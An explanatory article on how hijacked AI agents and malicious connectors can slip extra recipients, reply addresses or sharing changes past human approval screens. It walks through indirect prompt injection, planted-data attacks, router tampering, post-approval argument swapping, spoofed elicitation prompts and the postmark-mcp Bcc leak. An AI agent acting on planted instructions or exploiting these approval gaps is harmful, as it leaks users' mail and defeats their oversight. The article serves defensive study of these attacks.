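# Overlooked fields in emails, invitations and file shares prepared by hijacked AI agents

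## How an agent prepares an action and a person approves it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. A chatbot without tools can only draft an email, while an agent with access to a mailbox can also send it. Agents with other tools can create calendar events, share files or change account settings. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model only writes a request for an action, and ordinary software carries it out.

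Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them, so many products require a person's approval for riskier actions. The person sees a description of the action and approves or refuses it. But an email has more fields than the recipient and the body, and an attacker who can influence the agent may leave the visible content alone and change a blind copy or reply address instead. The person then approves an email that looks like the one the user wanted but also does something else. Attackers can exploit calendar invitations and file shares in similar ways.

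### From a request to a pending call

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the usual sequence. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the values it accepts. To use a tool, the model returns a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments, which are named values such as "to" or "bcc". The developer's application reads the call, runs the corresponding code and returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool or answer the user.

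A staged action is a tool call that the application has prepared but will run only after a person approves it. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the application stops when it reaches a tool that the developer has flagged for approval, and it saves the state of the run. After someone approves or rejects the call, the application resumes from the saved state. That state can stay in storage during a long review.

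OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, lists what an item awaiting approval contains: the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. A designer can therefore show the complete call on the approval screen, meaning whatever the approver sees before deciding, but doesn't have to. The sample code in the guide to human review prints only the tool's name and then approves the call. This sample is only a minimal demonstration, but finished products also differ in how much they show.

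Suppose Sam asks an agent to email the third-quarter sales report to Dana, Sam's manager. The agent finds the file, writes a cover note and prepares a call to the send_email tool. On the approval screen, Sam reads one sentence: "Send the Q3 sales report to Dana Reyes." The pending call looks like this.

| Argument | Value in the pending call | Does the sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| to | dana.reyes@example.com | By name, without the address |
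| bcc | records@example.net | No |
| replyTo | sam.okafor@example.net | No |
| subject | Q3 sales report | Roughly |
| body | Hi Dana, here is the Q3 report. Sam | No |
| attachment | q3-sales-report.pdf | Yes, though not by file name |

Sam and Dana both work at example.com. Everything in the sentence is true, and Dana would receive the right file with a sensible note, but so would a stranger at example.net. If Dana pressed Reply, the answer would go to an address with Sam's name at a domain unconnected to Sam.

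In *Approve What, Exactly?*, a study of approval steps for agents, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a very similar case. An agent emails a report to the user's boss, adds a blind copy, and describes the action accurately except for the copy. An approval screen with text written by the agent is called a narrated view, and a person who relies on it approves the agent's description of the tool call rather than the call itself. The alternative is a trusted card, which is built from the actual tool call by software that the agent cannot tamper with.

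### The fields at issue

- A blind copy (Bcc) goes to a recipient whom the email does not list to the others.
- A reply address (the Reply-To header) names where answers should go, which need not be the address that sent the email.
- Calendar guests are the people on an event's invitation list.
- A sharing permission determines who can open a file or folder and what they can do with it.
- A forwarding rule is a mailbox setting that automatically sends copies of later mail to another address.
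- Document metadata is information that a file carries besides its visible content, such as an author's name.

An unwanted blind copy leaks one email, while a forwarding rule keeps leaking mail until somebody removes it. Metadata differs from the other fields because it is not an argument in the call. The call in the example names q3-sales-report.pdf, but even a complete list of arguments would not show Sam what else is inside the file.

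A field can end up wrong because planted instructions steered the agent, planted data misled it, or another program altered the call. A better approval screen could help Sam catch the change only if it would be visible in a full view of the agent's call, with every argument and value shown.

### Planted instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A hijacked agent is one whose actions an attacker has steered, usually in this way. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Current agents generally give the model both in a single input.

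In the example, the agent might search Sam's mailbox for last quarter's cover note and open a stranger's message containing an instruction to add a recipient. The agent writes the stranger's address into the bcc argument and continues with the report. Such instructions can also come from sources other than email. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, points out that tool descriptions usually enter the model's input too, so a malicious description can influence the agent before it opens any messages.

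Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found attackers sending phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their users.

The success rate of such attacks depends a good deal on the attacker's effort. NIST tested an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, chat, banking and travel tasks from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks that testers developed specifically against that model reached 81%. In a separate comparison of five malicious tasks, making 25 attempts at each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model dates from October 2024 and the exact figures are out of date, but the gap between existing and tailored attacks is a reason to be careful with any low attack success rate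 from a standard test set.

A perfect view would reveal this kind of change, because the agent put the stranger's address in the call and Sam never asked for a blind copy. Sam might still overlook the address on the screen.

### Planted data

An attacker can also get a bad value into a field without giving the agent any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the agent keeps to the user's task but acts on a false fact.

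Sam asked for the report to go to "Dana" without giving an address, so the agent has to look it up. The mail tool returns each message as a record with an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. The mail service fills in the sender, so the agent has reason to trust it, but the body can contain anything its author likes. An attacker therefore sends Sam an email whose body imitates the layout of a second record, with Dana's name and a new address as the sender. The mail software treats this as one email with odd punctuation, but the model may read it as two emails, one of them from Dana, and put the new address in the "to" argument.

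Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in a compact form. Write I for the instructions, T for trusted data such as the sender field, U for untrusted data such as the body, and A for what the attacker adds to U. Slightly simplified, the two attacks are:

```
Instruction injection:  LLM(I, T, U + A)  ≈  LLM(I + A, T, U)
Data injection:         LLM(I, T, U + A)  ≈  LLM(I, T + A, U)
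```

In instruction injection, the model treats the attacker's text as part of its instructions, while in data injection it treats the text as trusted information from the mail service. Defences that separate instructions from data do not prevent data injection, because the model is confusing two kinds of data.

The imitation can be inexact because a language model interprets structure loosely, while a conventional program accepts only the precise characters that separate one field from the next. In tests with JSON, a common text format for structured data, the attack succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Against GPT-5.2, versions with the wrong punctuation worked about as well as the standard one.

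The team then compared both attacks on a complete agent in AgentDojo, again with GPT-5.2. The 935 existing attacks, which plant instructions, succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the 108 new attacks, which plant false data, succeeded 49.1% of the time. The first figure probably understates the risk from planted instructions, because similar stock attacks did poorly in NIST's tests until someone tailored them. The second figure counts false final answers as well as bad tool-call arguments, so it doesn't measure misdirected messages alone, and about half of the data attacks came from AgentDojo's office-work section. Even so, a model that ignored almost all planted instructions still accepted planted facts about half the time.

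The researchers also tried the technique on ChatGPT and Claude with email tools connected. When the user asked who had sent a message, both named the false sender. The demonstration did not produce a misaddressed email, so it is an inference, though a short one, that the agent would also write to the false address.

The agent may also use the false value later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user has an agent fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's account number, so the agent follows every step the user planned, in the right order, but pays the attacker.

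A perfect view would show Sam the wrong address without marking it as wrong. Sam would see a single recipient with the right name, no blind copy and the expected attachment. To catch the error, Sam would have to know Dana's real address or compare the one in the call with a directory that the attacker cannot write to. If the wrong value were opaque, such as a file identifier, most people could not catch the error.

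In one attack that Choi and colleagues examined, a forged comment on a software project misled Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into reporting that a maintainer of the project had recommended installing a package. The confirmation dialog displayed the actual command in full, but it also displayed the agent's description, which gave the maintainer's supposed recommendation as a reason to trust the command.

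Automated checks did little better. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter trained to detect injected instructions, flagged none of the 108 data attacks. AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, let 94 through and referred 14 to a human. It gave the correct reason for only one of those 14, so reviewers would mostly have looked for the wrong thing. The strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each value came from, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without the protection.

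### Changes by other software

The agent may write a correct call that another program then alters. What Sam can see depends on where along the path this happens.

The earliest point for tampering is between the model and the agent's own software. Many agents reach their model through a router, an intermediary service that offers several companies' models at one address. The router can read all the traffic, and as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the agent cannot tell the model's real response from a substitute. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) and found nine that were inserting malicious code. A router that can insert code into one argument of a call could also change an email address in another. If a router added the blind copy to Sam's email, a perfect view of the call as it reached the agent's software would show the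 addition, because the router made it before the approval. A narrated view might not show it, since the router can rewrite the narration too.

The screen cannot protect Sam from changes made after approval. That requires binding, a guarantee that the action executed is exactly the one approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks in which agents run, and could measure binding in eight. In four of those, the call could change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for instance, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the run resumed. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected a resumed run if its arguments no longer matched. To exploit such a gap, an attacker needs access to the saved state or to the interface that resumes the run, or code inside the agent's program; a planted email alone is not enough. The application could then send an email with an address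 in the bcc field, even though that field was empty when Sam approved the call.

The last program in the chain is the connector, the software that links an agent to a service such as Gmail. Many connectors are servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. A malicious connector can receive the call Sam approved, unchanged, and add a recipient when it sends the email. The postmark-mcp package did this in 2025. Even binding fails here if it covers only the call to the connector. The extra recipient would not appear in any view of the agent's call, so Sam would have to check the sent message, for example in the mail provider's delivery log.

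## What approval screens show and what they leave out

Approval steps are common in agent software. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval. But approval screens differ a great deal. Sam's pending email had six arguments, and a product could show all of them, a few of them, or only a sentence about a sales report.

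### Four kinds of screen

Sam's one-sentence screen was a narrated view. Everything in it was true, but an agent can also write a false description. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes earlier attacks that forged approval dialogs, so that a person approved a harmless description while a different action ran.

A template has a fixed layout, which software fills with values from the tool call. An email template might have lines for the recipient, subject and body. The developer chooses in advance which arguments the template shows, so a hijacked agent can't remove the recipient's line. But if the template has no line for replyTo, Sam won't see the reply address, even though nobody has tampered with the screen.

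The developer also chooses which form of a value to show. Kodathala and colleagues read the source code of a sample payment approval card that comes with Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The card shows the payee's name, which the merchant picks, while the signed approval covers the payee's identifier. Two different payees could therefore look identical on the card. An email approval template that showed "Dana Reyes" without the address would have the same problem.

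Other screens show the full arguments, meaning every name and value in the call, often as JSON in a panel that starts out collapsed. Sam would find both example.net addresses after opening the panel. But the raw call can be hard to read, and some values mean little by themselves, such as the string of random characters that may identify a file in a file-sharing call. Even a readable value can be misleading. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Wiz Research on approvals that involved a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file. The approval resolved the link differently from what the dialog showed.

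The agent can also stop at a draft and leave the last step to the ordinary mail, calendar or file application. Sam would open the draft in the mail program, review it and send it from there. He would see the draft as the mail service stored it, rather than a description written by the agent. But the mail window was designed for people who fill in the fields themselves and already know what they typed. If it collapses or omits a field, the value the agent entered stays hidden.

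A template or a full list of arguments counts as a trusted card only if software outside the agent's control builds it. Readers can rarely tell from a product's help page whether this is the case.

### What the MCP specification asks for

In the Model Context Protocol, the client is the application that contains the agent, and the server is the connector. The client displays the approval screen, so the specification's advice on screens applies to the client.

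*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers tool calls, says a client should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The client should also show the user the tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", which describes Sam's blind copy well. The specification also says a person should always be able to refuse a call, and the application should make clear which tools the model can use.

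The specification recommends all of this but does not require it. It uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations, and the passages on confirmation and tool inputs use SHOULD. The advice about inputs was already in the version of 5 November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, 2024) and has remained a recommendation through the version of 28 July 2026.

The protocol doesn't prescribe an interface, so clients can follow the recommendation to show a tool's input in different ways. A panel that lists every argument in plain view would satisfy it, and a collapsed block of JSON arguably would too. A view that shows only the agent's description of the call would not, because that description is not the tool's input.

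### Whether a screen appears at all

Sam can notice a blind copy on an approval screen only if the screen appears before the email goes out. ChatGPT and Claude both have settings under which it may not appear.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, in a copy from 1 September 2026, lists four permission levels. ChatGPT can ask before everything, ask only before making changes, approve low-risk actions by itself, or perform all supported actions without further prompts. The standard account-wide setting doesn't offer the last level, though it may be available for an individual app or connected account. OpenAI says that sending an email or invitation, or changing sharing settings, may need additional review. A user can loosen the setting from the approval card, where "Always allow" sometimes appears next to "Allow once".

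Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards email, and before it shares a file in Google Drive. The exception, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* (27 November 2026), is Auto mode, in which Claude can take these actions without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

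On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic lets owners set each of a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", so an owner can require approval for every email or for none. The controls apply to tools and categories of tools, and Anthropic does not describe a way to require approval only when an email has a blind copy or an outside recipient.

Remembered approvals can also let a changed field go unseen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, a guide to a setting for people who build and test connectors, describes an option to remember a user's approval of a tool for the rest of the conversation. Later calls to that tool may have quite different arguments. If Sam approved a harmless email and chose this option, a later email with a blind copy would go out without a prompt. OpenAI advises remembering approvals only for applications the user knows and trusts.

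Permissions can be even broader when an agent works through a browser. Anthropic explains that in Claude's Chrome extension, "Allow this action" covers one action, while "Always allow actions on this site" lets Claude take several on that website without asking each time. On a webmail site, the second option could cover both writing an email and changing a mailbox setting.

The connector may also affect whether the user is asked for approval. MCP servers can attach hints to their tools, for example that a tool only reads data or can destroy something. On the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggested that a client might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask for confirmation before using a destructive one. The specification requires clients to treat such hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted. ChatGPT's developer mode respects the read-only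 hint and treats any tool without it as one that makes changes, which requires confirmation by default. On that description, a connector could avoid the default prompt by falsely labeling its sending tool read-only.

Some runs also begin without a request from the user. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* (29 November 2026), eligible users can set up a task that starts when a new Gmail message arrives. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. A stranger's email can therefore start the run, and Sam might see the approval card hours later, with no recent request to compare it with.

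### What ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor show

OpenAI's help page describes the ordinary ChatGPT approval card only as a card "describing the app and the proposed action". OpenAI tells users to review the app, the account and the action before they approve, but it names no fields, so Sam can't learn from the page whether the card would list a blind copy, a calendar guest or a sharing permission. OpenAI also doesn't explain there whether the model or a template writes the description, so Sam can't tell from the page whether the card is a narrated view.

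ChatGPT gained the ability to send email from a chat in June 2026, and Graham Barlow tried it the next day for TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. ChatGPT displayed a dialog that explained the action and offered Allow and Deny. Barlow clicked Details, read the exact email and then allowed it. A hurried user could presumably have pressed Allow without opening Details. Barlow doesn't list the address fields shown there, so it is unclear whether a blind copy or reply address would have appeared. ChatGPT could not yet attach files to such emails.

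iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* describes another part of the same feature. ChatGPT puts the email in an editing block that resembles an ordinary composer, and the user adds the recipient's address and approves the sending. That would give some protection against planted data. An attacker who had misled the agent about Dana's address would gain nothing if Sam typed the address from memory. The review doesn't mention blind copies or reply addresses.

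Developer mode shows much more. In a copy of OpenAI's guide from 4 June 2026, users can expand every tool call to see the full JSON of its input and output, so Sam could check any argument with one click. OpenAI urges users to review the input carefully before they confirm a change. However, it labels the mode an elevated risk and intends it for developers who know how to configure and test connectors safely.

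Certain ChatGPT plugins support asset trades, and the user must review each trade in a confirmation flow that the financial provider controls. A permission saved in ChatGPT does not authorize trades. OpenAI describes no such arrangement for email, although a mail provider could in principle control the screen on which users confirm messages.

According to Anthropic's help page, Claude can send mail, manage the attendee lists of calendar events and share Drive files, and by default the user must explicitly approve each action Claude takes for them outside Auto mode. The page doesn't state whether the approval prompt lists addresses, guests or the level of access, though the prompt may well show every field.

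It is also unclear which fields Claude could set. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the connector's entry in Claude's directory, listed 24 tools on 3 December 2026, including send_message, forward, create_draft and create_filter, but not their arguments. If send_message had no argument for a reply address, the agent could not set one through that tool, and leaving the reply address off the screen would do no harm. A separate Anthropic guide still described the Gmail connector as read-only on 1 December 2026, but it is probably out of date, since both the tool list and the Google Workspace page include sending.

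Claude can also leave the final step to the user. It can prepare an email with the create_draft tool for the user to send from Gmail. It can also open a Google file in a pane beside the chat, where the user can set the sharing in a share dialog.

Software updates can change what an approval screen shows. In August 2026, the approval prompt in Cursor, an AI code editor that can use MCP connectors, stopped showing arguments after a change to how the editor displayed tool calls. A reply in *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, a thread on Cursor's forum, confirmed that users could not review the input before they allowed or refused a call. The user in that thread was worried about a tool that runs database commands, but the fault affected MCP arguments in general, so it would also have hidden the recipients in an email connector's calls. According to *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*,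 another thread on the forum, the change was unintended and the details reappeared only after the call had run.

The workaround suggested in both threads is to keep risky tools off automatic approval and ask the agent to write out the exact arguments in the chat before calling the tool. This helps against honest mistakes, but it is much weaker against a hijacked agent because the user relies on the agent's own account of the call instead of a display of the real one.

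### Fields and screens compared

The table describes each screen as of the date in its row. "One click away" means the user has to expand something to see the field. "Undocumented" means the material described above does not establish whether or how the screen shows the field. A dash means the field does not apply to that screen.

| Screen and date | Message text | To | Bcc | Reply-To | Calendar guests | Sharing permission | Forwarding address |
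|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT approval card, 1 September 2026 | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| ChatGPT email dialog, June 2026 | One click away | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT email editing block, as launched in June 2026 | Visible | Visible (user enters it) | Undocumented | Undocumented | – | – | – |
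| ChatGPT developer mode, 4 June 2026 | One click away | One click away | One click away | One click away | One click away | One click away | One click away |
| Claude approval prompt, 27 November 2026 | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Cursor prompt for MCP tools, August 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
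| Gemini in Workspace; Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Gmail and Outlook compose windows | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – | – | – |
| Google Calendar event window | – | – | – | – | Not checked | – | – |
| Google Drive share window | – | – | – | – | – | Not checked | – |

The entries for developer mode and Cursor assume a connector whose tool has the relevant argument. "Not checked" does not imply an answer either way. The comparison does not cover Google's or Microsoft's documentation for these screens, or the confirmation text that developers write for Copilot plugins. In June, Barlow asked the Gemini chatbot to send an email, and it replied that it couldn't. However, a chatbot's account of its own abilities is weak evidence, and the test did not cover Gemini in Workspace.

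Among the screens with a dated entry, only developer mode clearly lets users see a blind copy before approving, and they have to open a view to see it. Cursor's prompt hid the field because of a bug. For the other screens, a careful user would have to create a test email with a blind copy and check what the screen shows.

### What agent runtimes leave to the developer

Many agents run on general-purpose runtimes that pause them for approval. In an October 2026 audit, Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of these runtimes. They ran experiments and read code and documentation, but their findings about approval screens come only from the reading.

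The team wrote a test program for each of nine runtimes and ran it in an isolated environment. A stub replaced the language model, so the results don't depend on how a particular model behaves. Eight of the nine appear in the table of binding results below. The ninth, the smolagents library, has no built-in approval step, so its row in the audit is empty. OpenClaw, the tenth runtime, can't run without a live model, so the team only inspected its released code. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two relevant mechanisms, which brings the audit to twelve rows. The audit does not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. The team wrote manual test procedures for those three but did not run them.

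The researchers judge that every runtime with structured arguments leaves the display to the developer, who can print every argument, put some in a template, or let the model summarise the call. The audit therefore rates most runtimes as partly adequate, because the screen is faithful only if the developer builds it from the structured data. The researchers treat this rating as a judgement because an experiment would need a reference screen, which the runtimes don't have. They exclude all 32 such judgements from the audit's counts.

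OpenClaw is the exception. Its card for approving commands makes invisible characters visible, limits the length of what it shows and blacks out secrets. This finding also comes from the code, and the card covers commands that run on a computer, so we can't infer from it how an email would look.

Anthropic's kit for building agents, which the audit did not include, also lets the developer decide what the approval screen shows. When Claude needs permission to use a tool, Anthropic explains, the kit calls a function written by the developer and passes it the tool's name and input. The sample function contains only a comment with instructions to prompt the user and return the decision. So one product could show a blind copy while another omits it, even if both use the same kit, model and mail connector.

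### What the audit measured

The researchers tested binding experimentally. They distinguished three parties who might change a call while it waits: an approver who edits the arguments on the screen, a party that can tell the runtime to resume a paused run, and a party that can write to the storage where the run waits. They didn't count the approver's edits as a failure, because editing is a legitimate feature. A runtime passed if neither of the other two parties could change what executed. It got a partial result if only the party with storage access could, and failed if the party resuming the run could.

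Of the eight rows where the audit could measure binding, three passed, one was partial and four failed.

| Runtime and version | Result | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | It rejected a resumed run whose arguments differed |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, approval of code | Pass | It ran exactly the code that the approver had accepted |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | The arguments stay on the server |
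| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | It resisted five mismatched confirmations, but someone who can write to its session store can swap arguments |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | It ran the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before a tool call | Fail, low severity | A later piece of add-on code could change arguments that an earlier one had approved |

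An attacker needs different access to exploit each failure. In Pydantic AI, whoever resumes the run supplies the conversation history, and the runtime takes the arguments from that history. In CrewAI, the attacker must already have code inside the application, which is presumably why the researchers rated the gap as minor.

Agno also shows the risk of relying on a published list of affected versions. An earlier report on this type of attack had listed versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues ran one test against 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest release they measured, and could swap the arguments in all three. Upgrading to 3.0.10 would therefore not have fixed the problem.

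The experiments also tested whether one approval could run an action twice. In five rows it could, if someone rolled the run back to an earlier saved state and resumed it. After the rollback, the runtime has no record of having used the approval, and the approval has no expiry date or one-time code of its own to prevent reuse. One click could therefore send Sam's email twice. The approval steps in CrewAI and AutoGen avoided this because they require a new approval for every call.

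No runtime limited the number of pending approval requests in the seven rows where the team could measure this. In the five runtimes with a built-in pause, a single model turn raised 20 approval requests. A hijacked agent could hide the request to send the email with the blind copy among 19 harmless requests.

The runtime's records also would not settle a later dispute about the approval. Based on the researchers' reading of the interfaces, the runtimes store an approval as a simple flag, and none produces a signed record that an outsider could check. If Sam later insisted that the screen had shown no blind copy, the flag would show that someone had approved something, but not what the screen had displayed.

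These results concern each runtime's documented approval feature. Developers can add protection around it, and the researchers mention displaying the arguments carefully, giving each approval a one-time code, and letting only a trusted service resume runs.

### Questions written by a connector

MCP has a second kind of prompt, called elicitation, in which a connector asks the user for something in the middle of a call. In Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the connector writes a message and may add a short form. The client must show which connector is asking, let the user decline or cancel, and let them review and change their answers before it sends them. If the form has default values, a client that supports them should fill them in beforehand.

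A developer could easily use elicitation as an approval step, showing a message such as "Send this email?" with an accept button. But the message comes from the server, and none of those requirements ensures that it matches what the server will do next. The screen is close to a narrated view, except that the narration comes from the connector.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this by running a client and a server on the MCP Python SDK with placeholder data. In one test, the server made a payment of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another. The two consent requests were byte-for-byte identical, so an approver couldn't have told the payments apart, and both went through after the client answered "accept". Similarly, a mail connector could ask "Send the report to Dana?" whether or not the email also had a blind-copied recipient.

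In other tests, the server sent a 521-character message containing 400 blank Braille characters, 50 invisible Korean filler characters and a control character that reverses text direction. The client received it unchanged. Such padding can push part of a message off the screen. The server also sent text that imitated trusted labels while the tool paid a different account, and the client received that unchanged too.

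The researchers ran these tests on the software kit, not on a finished product. The tests show what reaches the client, which could still strip out invisible characters or mark the server's text as unverified before anyone reads it.

The result is consistent with MCP's pass in the audit of binding. That pass means that nobody who resumes a call can swap its arguments, because they stay on the server. But the user's "accept" answers the server's question and isn't tied to any particular action. The server can keep the arguments intact and still send the user a question that omits them.

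The specification has a separate mode for sensitive matters, in which the client displays a web page's domain, gets the user's consent, and then sends the user to the page. Servers must use this mode for passwords and payment credentials. Confirming an email recipient involves no such secret, so a connector may use an ordinary form for it. To compensate, the client could display the arguments of its original tool call, as the specification recommends, so that the user can check the connector's question against the recipients in those arguments.

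## Blind copies and added recipients

Every email has two sets of addresses. Mail servers deliver the message to the addresses on a delivery list, but recipients see only the addresses in the headers, which are the lines at the top such as From, To and Subject. A blind copy goes to an address that is on the delivery list but not in the headers, so Dana could read every line of Sam's email without learning that records@example.net had also received it.

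### Why other recipients can't see a blind copy

Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, sets out the rules by which mail servers exchange messages. The sending software first names each recipient in a separate RCPT TO command. After a DATA command, it then transmits the message itself, headers included. Slightly simplified, Sam's email would travel like this:

```
RCPT TO:<dana.reyes@example.com>
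RCPT TO:<records@example.net>
DATA
From: sam.okafor@example.com
To: dana.reyes@example.com
Reply-To: sam.okafor@example.net
Subject: Q3 sales report

Hi Dana, here is the Q3 report. Sam
[attachment: q3-sales-report.pdf]
```

The server takes the destinations from the first two lines and ignores the To line further down. The email provider MailPace gives a similar example with three delivery addresses, only two of which appear in the headers. The third person gets a blind copy. Such mismatches are normal in email. The IETF's *Discussion of 'blind' copies and RCPT* (2021), an exchange among the engineers who maintain the email standards, points out that the rules allow a delivery command to name an address that the headers omit.

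An extra RCPT TO line adds the stranger to the delivery list, and everyone on that list receives the full message sent after DATA, including the subject, body and attachment.

A second standard, *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), gives the To, Cc and Bcc headers the same form, a list of addresses. It distinguishes them only by their use, with To for the main recipients, Cc for open copies and Bcc for blind ones.

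Mail software can handle a Bcc line in three ways, according to Resnick. It can delete the line and send everyone the same message. It can delete the line from Dana's copy but keep it in the copy for the blind-copied person. Or it can send a Bcc line with no addresses, which shows recipients that somebody got a blind copy but not who. Dana could detect the blind copy only in the third case, and probably only if she inspected the headers.

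Dana's reply wouldn't expose the stranger either, because "Reply all" uses the addresses in her copy of the message, and the stranger's isn't there. So the stranger wouldn't receive her reply unless the attacker had also changed another field, such as the reply address.

Dana can see an address added to Cc and ask Sam about it, but by then the stranger already has the report.

### From the tool call to the inbox

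In Sam's example, the stranger's address starts out as the bcc argument in the agent's tool call. Once Sam approves, the application passes the call to the connector, which converts it into a request in the mail service's format. The mail service puts both addresses on the delivery list, leaves the stranger's out of the headers of Dana's copy, and sends the email.

The connector could also add the address later. The mail service would then receive a request with a Bcc value, just as it would if Sam had asked for a blind copy. Blind copies have many legitimate uses, such as filing a copy of each invoice, so the service would have no obvious reason to reject the request.

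### The postmark-mcp package

A connector added a blind-copy address to emails in September 2025. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had released an experimental MCP connector on the code-sharing site GitHub. Postmark's *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server* shows an example call to the sending tool with a recipient, a subject, a text body and a tag for sorting messages, but no blind copy.

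Postmark had not published the connector on npm, the main package registry for the JavaScript programming language. According to The Hacker News (2025), an npm user with 31 other packages uploaded a copy there on 15 September under the same name, postmark-mcp. The copy worked, and its code still credited Jabal Torres, the Postmark employee who had created the original.

The security company Koi counted fifteen clean versions. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that put a fixed address at giftshop.club in the Bcc field of outgoing email. Koi thought the domain might be another of the developer's side projects.

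The clean versions had little time to build trust, although Koi and Postmark both describe that as their purpose. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates every release, from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, between 15 and 17 September, so the clean period lasted about two days. Postmark's name and a working copy of its code probably did more to gain users' trust.

Koi's automated monitoring flagged the change in version 1.0.16, and its researchers then found the added line. The developer didn't answer their request for an explanation but soon deleted the package from npm. Koi published its findings on 25 September. The next day, OSV, a public database of malicious packages, listed postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16 (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

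Deleting the package stopped new installations from npm but did not remove existing ones. Koi pointed out that an installed package would keep sending blind copies until the computer's owner removed it.

Postmark said in its statement that it had no involvement with the package and that its own email service was secure and unaffected. It told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs, and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email during the period.

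### How much email leaked

The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Some of these must have been of the clean versions. The total also differs from the number of users because automated build systems and sites that mirror npm download packages too, sometimes once for every version.

Koi presented its widely repeated estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day as a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, each at a different organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the connector.

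The weekly download figure is the only measured number in that calculation. If 2% of downloads were in active use instead of 20%, the same method would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day. The package was on npm for less than two weeks and was downloaded only slightly more than 1,500 times in total, so "1,500 downloads a week" does not describe a steady flow of new users.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reported 15,000 users. This looks like a mistake, because a fifth of that number would be 3,000 organisations and the article gives 300.

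Neither Koi nor Postmark published a count of stolen emails. The recorded downloads show that the package had some reach, but we can't tell from them whether the attacker received dozens of emails or many thousands.

### Why the agent's call looked normal

Snyk published the full code of version 1.0.18, which shows that the connector inserted the blind copy address while preparing the request to Postmark. The model had no way to add a blind copy because the sending tool had no bcc argument. The tool accepted eight arguments: the recipient, subject, plain text body, formatted body, sender, tag, a reference to an earlier message, and attachment addresses.

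Snyk's code shows that the agent received no instruction to add the blind copy, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* described the line as telling agents to do so. The attack didn't involve a prompt injection, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would have leaked just as much.

Even a complete view of the agent's call would therefore have shown Sam nothing wrong. Asking the agent afterwards who received the email would not have helped either. The connector's confirmation gave the message's identifier, main recipient and subject, but not the blind copy, so the agent could have reported only Dana's address.

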